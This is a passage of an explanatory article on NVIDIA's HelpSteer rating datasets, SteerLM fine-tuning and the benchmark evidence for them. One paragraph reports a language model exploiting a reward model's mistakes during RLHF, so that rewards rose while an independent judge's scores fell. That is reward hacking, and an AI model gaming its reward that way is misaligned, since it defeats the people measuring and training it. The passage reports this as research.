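Noisy labels are one possible explanation. In the paper on the comparison data, Wang and colleagues cite the older datasets' scores below 60% on Chat-Hard as a sign of poor data quality. Noise would lower Chat-Hard scores most, because telling great responses from good ones takes precise ratings. It would have little effect on Chat, where the differences are obvious. HelpSteer's scores on both fit this pattern.

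This explanation fits the Reasoning score less well, because Open Assistant scored just as badly on Chat-Hard and still reached 89.9% on Reasoning. Missing subject matter explains that gap better. HelpSteer's task list has no category for mathematics, programming or dangerous requests. HH-RLHF, which includes deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, scored much better on Safety.

Subject matter can't explain everything either. NVIDIA filtered programming prompts out of HelpSteer2 and had annotators flag unsafe content, yet the resulting model scored above 90% on both reasoning and safety. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to recognize factual correctness helps with reasoning, and that people associate helpfulness with safety. If so, more precise ratings and more varied responses could make up for some missing topics. Having several people re-rate HelpSteer's responses would help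 show how much rating noise contributed.

RewardBench had faults too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answers to RewardBench's math problems appear in a box, while the wrong ones follow the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore gain or lose many points by favoring one format. By then the best models scored above 95%, and NVIDIA had stopped using the test.

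### Whether five attributes help a reward model

NVIDIA justified HelpSteer by arguing that a model learns more from separate ratings than from a single judgement. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 by training one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone.

| Ratings used | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
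| All five | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The gap is small, but it doesn't suggest that the four extra ratings improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that the five goals may conflict, and that a model with five outputs needs a formula to combine them into one score. The result isn't surprising, since correctness ratings correlate closely with helpfulness ratings.

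Accuracy on a fixed test may not show the benefit, though, because reward models also have to withstand a language model that is learning to exploit their mistakes. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model on ordinary comparisons and HelpSteer2's attribute ratings at the same time. They used only rated responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added labels but no new text.

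They then used the reward model for RLHF on prompts unlike its training data, with a larger reward model as an independent judge. Under a rival method that separated only length from quality, rewards rose while the judge's scores fell. With the attribute ratings, both rose. This held even when they took the reward from the comparison output alone, so the ratings had improved what the reward model learned internally. The judge was also a model trained on preferences, and people might have scored the responses differently.

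### The move to comparisons

NVIDIA later collected comparisons as well as ratings. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that the best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7 on RewardBench, about the same as the 93.0 from training on helpfulness ratings. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second gave 93.7, and a further adjustment raised that to 94.1, the top score at the time.

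HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, contains preferences between pairs of responses instead of attribute ratings. Annotators chose the better response, said how much better it was, and explained the choice in one or two sentences. The dataset has 40,476 samples and covers 13 natural languages besides English. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions contributed. They needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts and experience as software engineers to judge code. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, again after removing samples with wide disagreement.

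Reward models' bias toward long answers, the problem that had prompted the attribute ratings, remained. A reward model trained on the English part of the data picked a short right answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. A model trained on the other languages dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the cause lies somewhere in the data and not in comparisons themselves.

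### Later uses of the original ratings

Researchers still use HelpSteer to test methods that control several qualities at once. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) used five reward models trained on HelpSteer, one per attribute, to score responses from models built to balance all five. With equal weights, their method averaged 62.1, against 61.1 for the next best. Any noise in the original ratings passes into those reward models. The average also rises with complexity and verbosity, so a wordier response can score higher.

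*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of steering a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to make its responses more helpful and coherent but less verbose. All three alter the model's internal activations as it generates text. GPT-4o scored the responses to 500 prompts using HelpSteer's written scale.

| Method | HelpSteer labels used | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
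|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | Ratings, to select responses above 2 for helpfulness, above 3 for coherence and below 2 for verbosity | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | Ratings, to pick 500 good and 500 bad examples per attribute | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | None (questions only) | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Both methods that used the human ratings made the model less helpful and less coherent. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute this to the ratings. One plausible cause is the age of the responses, since examples that counted as good for NVIDIA's 2023 model may be worse than what a newer model already writes. ORBIT avoided this problem by using only HelpSteer's questions and defining each quality with its own contrasting prompts.

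## Training and testing Llama 2 70B with the ratings

NVIDIA used the ratings indirectly to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. It first trained a smaller model on the ratings to score text, then used that model to score the responses in the Open Assistant dataset. Finally, it trained Llama 2 70B to write the Open Assistant responses, with their scores included in the input. It did not train Llama 2 70B to write HelpSteer's responses.

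### From ratings to a fine-tuned model

Wang and colleagues built the smaller model, SteerLM's attribute prediction model, from Llama 2 13B after early trials showed little benefit from the 70B version, which needs much more compute. They trained it on both HelpSteer and Open Assistant to predict nine scores: HelpSteer's five attributes and Open Assistant's ratings for quality, toxicity, humor and creativity.

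Neither dataset had all nine labels, so the trained predictor then scored every Open Assistant response on all nine. In *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, NVIDIA's tutorial for repeating the work, only the Open Assistant files are scored this way, and the 70B model is trained only on them.

Dong and colleagues give another reason to use predicted scores even where human ones exist. Volunteers misread instructions and differ in strictness, and a model trained on many people's ratings can reduce some of the resulting inconsistency. But it can't remove a bias that the annotators share. The predictor also had to apply what it learned from HelpSteer's long business prompts to Open Assistant's short conversational ones, and Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately it did so.

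The last step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. The 70B model receives a prompt and the scores of a response, and learns to predict the response itself. Dong and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)\sim D'}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $v$ the scores, $y$ the response and $D'$ the relabelled dataset. $P_\phi$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\phi$, gives to the next token $y_t$ after the scores, the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A token given 90% probability adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 10% adds 2.30. The formula sums these values over each response and averages the sums over the dataset.

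Without $v$, this is the ordinary SFT loss, which trains a model to imitate right and wrong answers equally. Including $v$ means that a wrong answer should follow a low correctness score, so the model can learn from it what low-scoring text looks like. When prompting the trained model, the user asks for a high score.

The scores are plain text that follows the user's message. In the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, the default line starts with `quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0` and then sets all five HelpSteer attributes to 4, ending in `complexity:4,verbosity:4`. The model is therefore set to give the longest and most complex answers on the scale by default, but a user who wants a short answer can change the last number to 0.

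This design limits how much HelpSteer could help with summarization and the other weak tasks. The 70B model still trains only on Open Assistant's conversations, not on HelpSteer's reference texts. The ratings can help it distinguish good responses from bad ones in those conversations, but they can't add the kinds of task that the conversations lack.

### Changes from the first SteerLM paper

| | First SteerLM paper | HelpSteer |
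|---|---|---|
| Score range | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
| Predictor's output | Scores written out as text | A number for each attribute |
| Fine-tuning text | Open Assistant, HH-RLHF and 910 examples about the model's identity | Open Assistant |
| Bootstrapping | Yes | No |

The new predictor has a regression head for each attribute, a small added layer that turns the model's internal representation of the response into a number. Regression suits ratings because it can count a prediction of 3 as a smaller error than a prediction of 0 when the correct rating is 4, whereas a model that writes ratings as text has to learn the order of the digits. Wang and colleagues found that regression worked better.

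In bootstrapping, the fine-tuned model writes new responses with quality set to the maximum, the predictor scores them, and the model trains again on its own output. Wang and colleagues dropped this step because it helped very little.

### The benchmark results

The main test was MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the model's final score is the average.

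Two of the comparison models used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a reward model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The RLHF and DPO models started from the plain SFT model, which had been trained on Open Assistant data without scores. Llama 2 70B Chat is Meta's chat version of the same base model.

| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) | GPU-hours |
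|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 | Not published |
| Plain SFT | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 | 1,024 |

SteerLM did best in humanities (9.7), STEM (9.2), extraction (8.98) and roleplay (8.9). It scored 7.92 for writing and 6.35 for reasoning, and did worst in coding (4.75) and math (4.55). Of the five weak Open Assistant tasks, only extraction has its own category, which has just ten questions.

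TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, using 817 questions on subjects such as health, finance and law. In the version used here, the model receives four or five possible answers to each question instead of writing its own, and its score is the share of probability it assigns to the true ones. SteerLM again scored highest, 3 percentage points above Llama 2 Chat and about 6 above the RLHF and DPO models.

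The compute figures amount to 6 hours for SteerLM and 28 for RLHF on NVIDIA's 256 A100 chips, but it is unclear which training stages they include. DPO on Open Assistant has the same figure as the SFT model it started from, so the DPO figures seem to leave out the SFT stage. If the RLHF figure also leaves it out, the full gap between SteerLM and RLHF is wider. None of the figures includes collecting human judgements.

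Wang and colleagues called 7.54 the highest score among open models that didn't need training data from more powerful models such as GPT-4. On the model card, NVIDIA dates the ranking to 15 November 2023 and limits it to models that allow commercial use and were trained on open datasets. These conditions exclude GPT-4, which scored 8.99 at the time, and two open models trained on the output of OpenAI's models, OpenChat 3.5 (7.81) and WizardLM 70B (7.71). Wang and colleagues kept the word "currently" in the conference abstract of June 2024, although the ranking dates from November 2023.

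MT-Bench no longer separates the best models. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes leading models as near the MT-Bench ceiling, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 9 out of 10.

### How far to trust the judge

According to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench agree with human preferences 80% of the time, but GPT-4 favors certain styles and the benchmark has few questions.

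For the 30 math, coding and reasoning questions, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer it generated. When Wang and colleagues checked these references for the HelpSteer2 paper, they found 13 wrong. These errors affect three of the categories in which they had reported large gains over Llama 2 Chat.

They then switched to a newer GPT-4 model and corrected the references. SteerLM's score fell to 6.57 and Llama 2 Chat's to 6.01, which reduced SteerLM's lead from 0.68 to 0.56.

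Answer length may also have raised SteerLM's score, because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers and SteerLM's were twice as long as plain SFT's. Llama 2 Chat's answers were even longer but scored lower, so length can't explain SteerLM's lead over that model. It could explain part of the lead over the RLHF and DPO models, whose answers were about a third shorter than SteerLM's. Rerunning MT-Bench with SteerLM's verbosity set lower would have tested this directly. Wang and colleagues varied the verbosity setting but reported only its effect on length.

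### Separating the method from the data

A larger problem with the comparison is that nobody applied RLHF or DPO to HelpSteer, so the table compares a new method on new data with older methods on older data. Testing those methods on HelpSteer was feasible, because for any two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher helpfulness score can be treated as preferred. Wang and colleagues later prepared HelpSteer2 for DPO this way.

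The best evidence on this point comes from ablations, in which Wang and colleagues trained the 70B model again with some of the scores left out:

| Scores left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
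| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |
| All five from HelpSteer | 6.90 | 0.539 | 6.14 | 7.95 | 825 |
| All four from Open Assistant | 7.36 | 0.556 | 3.24 | 8.48 | 1,022 |
| All nine (plain SFT) | 6.29 | 0.493 | 8.20 | 7.85 | 604 |

With only the Open Assistant ratings, SteerLM reached 6.90, below the RLHF model and both DPO models. With only the HelpSteer ratings it reached 7.36, and with both sets 7.54. SteerLM beat the other methods only when its training included the HelpSteer ratings, but RLHF might have improved just as much with them.

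Later results suggest the choice of method matters less when the data is the same. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started from a Llama 3 70B model that scored 7.96 with the newer judge, and trained it on the same ratings with each method. DPO raised the score to 8.04, RLHF to 8.13 and SteerLM to 8.17. A revised version of SteerLM reached 8.28. On TruthfulQA, DPO scored 4 percentage points higher than SteerLM. But the starting model was already strong, and the methods might have differed more on the weaker model of 2023.

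### What each attribute contributed

Removing any one of the five attributes lowered the MT-Bench score. Wang and colleagues say it also worsens the measure that corresponds to that attribute. They measure helpfulness with MT-Bench, correctness with TruthfulQA and verbosity with mean length. For complexity, they use a reading grade, the US school year that a text suits, calculated from the length of its sentences and words. For coherence, they use perplexity, which is lower when a language model (here Llama 2 13B) predicts the text better.

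All five measures moved in the expected direction, but only two clearly responded to the attribute they measure. Reading grade fell most when complexity was removed, and length fell most when verbosity was removed.

The other three look much less specific. TruthfulQA fell by 1.4 points without the correctness score, but by 4.0 without verbosity and by more than 1.4 without coherence or complexity. Perplexity got worse without coherence, but even worse without helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. MT-Bench fell least when helpfulness was the missing score. This may be partly because the attributes overlap, so the remaining scores can stand in for a missing one.

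Removing correctness alone lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.62 points, almost as much as removing all five attributes. This is surprising because correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 in HelpSteer, so helpfulness should cover much of what correctness adds. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model without explicit training for truthfulness becomes much less helpful. They also found that removing helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score, which they take as a sign that optimizing for helpfulness alone may harm correctness.

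Both readings are possible, but each row seems to come from a single training run, and the test is small. For example, the Open Assistant scores raised the average by 0.18 points, or about 29 points in total over 160 answers. Three answers going from a 1 to a 10 would account for 27 of those points.

TruthfulQA and perplexity are also imperfect stand-ins for HelpSteer's correctness and coherence ratings. The correctness rating covers whether a response is complete and does the task, while TruthfulQA measures only how well a model chooses between ready-made answers. Predictable text scores better on perplexity, even when it is repetitive, but repetition lowers coherence under HelpSteer's guidelines.

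### What people preferred

Wang and colleagues also recruited 12 volunteers with at least an undergraduate education in computer science or a related field. Each volunteer ranked three models' unlabelled answers to 20 of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench. Each question received three rankings, for a total of 240.

SteerLM beat Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of the rankings and the RLHF model in 62.9%. Agreement between volunteers was modest, with a kappa of 0.383.

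The 240 rankings aren't independent, because three people ranked the same answers and partly agreed. Treating them as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Using kappa as a rough measure of the agreement widens the margin to about 8 points. The 95% interval for the win rate over Llama 2 Chat is then 49% to 66%, which just includes a tie. The win over the RLHF model is clearer, with an interval of 55% to 71%.

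Larger public votes don't show SteerLM leading Llama 2 Chat. Visitors to the website LMArena enter their own prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In March 2024, SteerLM was rated 1,076 there and Llama 2 Chat was rated 1,082. For hard prompts, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) rates SteerLM at 1,141 ± 21, from 790 votes, and Llama 2 Chat at 1,155 ± 8, from 9,692 votes, which is a statistical tie. A true win rate of 57.5% would put SteerLM about 53 points ahead, and these figures make such a lead unlikely for the prompts that visitors enter.

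Even a tie is some evidence that the ratings were useful, because NVIDIA came close to Meta's model without Meta's 1.4 million private comparisons or 27,540 private example responses.

### Changing the scores at run time

Wang and colleagues also tested the adjustable settings. Raising the requested verbosity increased the mean response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the requested complexity increased the reading grade only from 8.5 to 9.1.

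Character count is a reasonable measure of the first effect. Although the verbosity rating depends partly on the prompt, a longer answer to the same prompt is usually more verbose. Like the rating, a character count doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

Complexity is harder to interpret. The reading grade changed by 0.6 school years, which is tiny on a scale that runs from a child's language to an expert's. But the reading grade may be missing some of the effect, because its formula uses only the length of words and sentences and can't detect how unfamiliar a term is. For example, when asked what gravity is, the model gave a simple answer about a force that causes the tides and a complex one about the curvature of spacetime.

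The control may also be weak. About two thirds of the variation in HelpSteer's complexity scores comes from the prompt, so the predictor may have learned to score the topic more than the wording. The 70B model would then have trained on few examples of the same question answered at very different levels. Human ratings of the adjusted answers on HelpSteer's own scale would have helped show whether the control was weak or the measure was poor.
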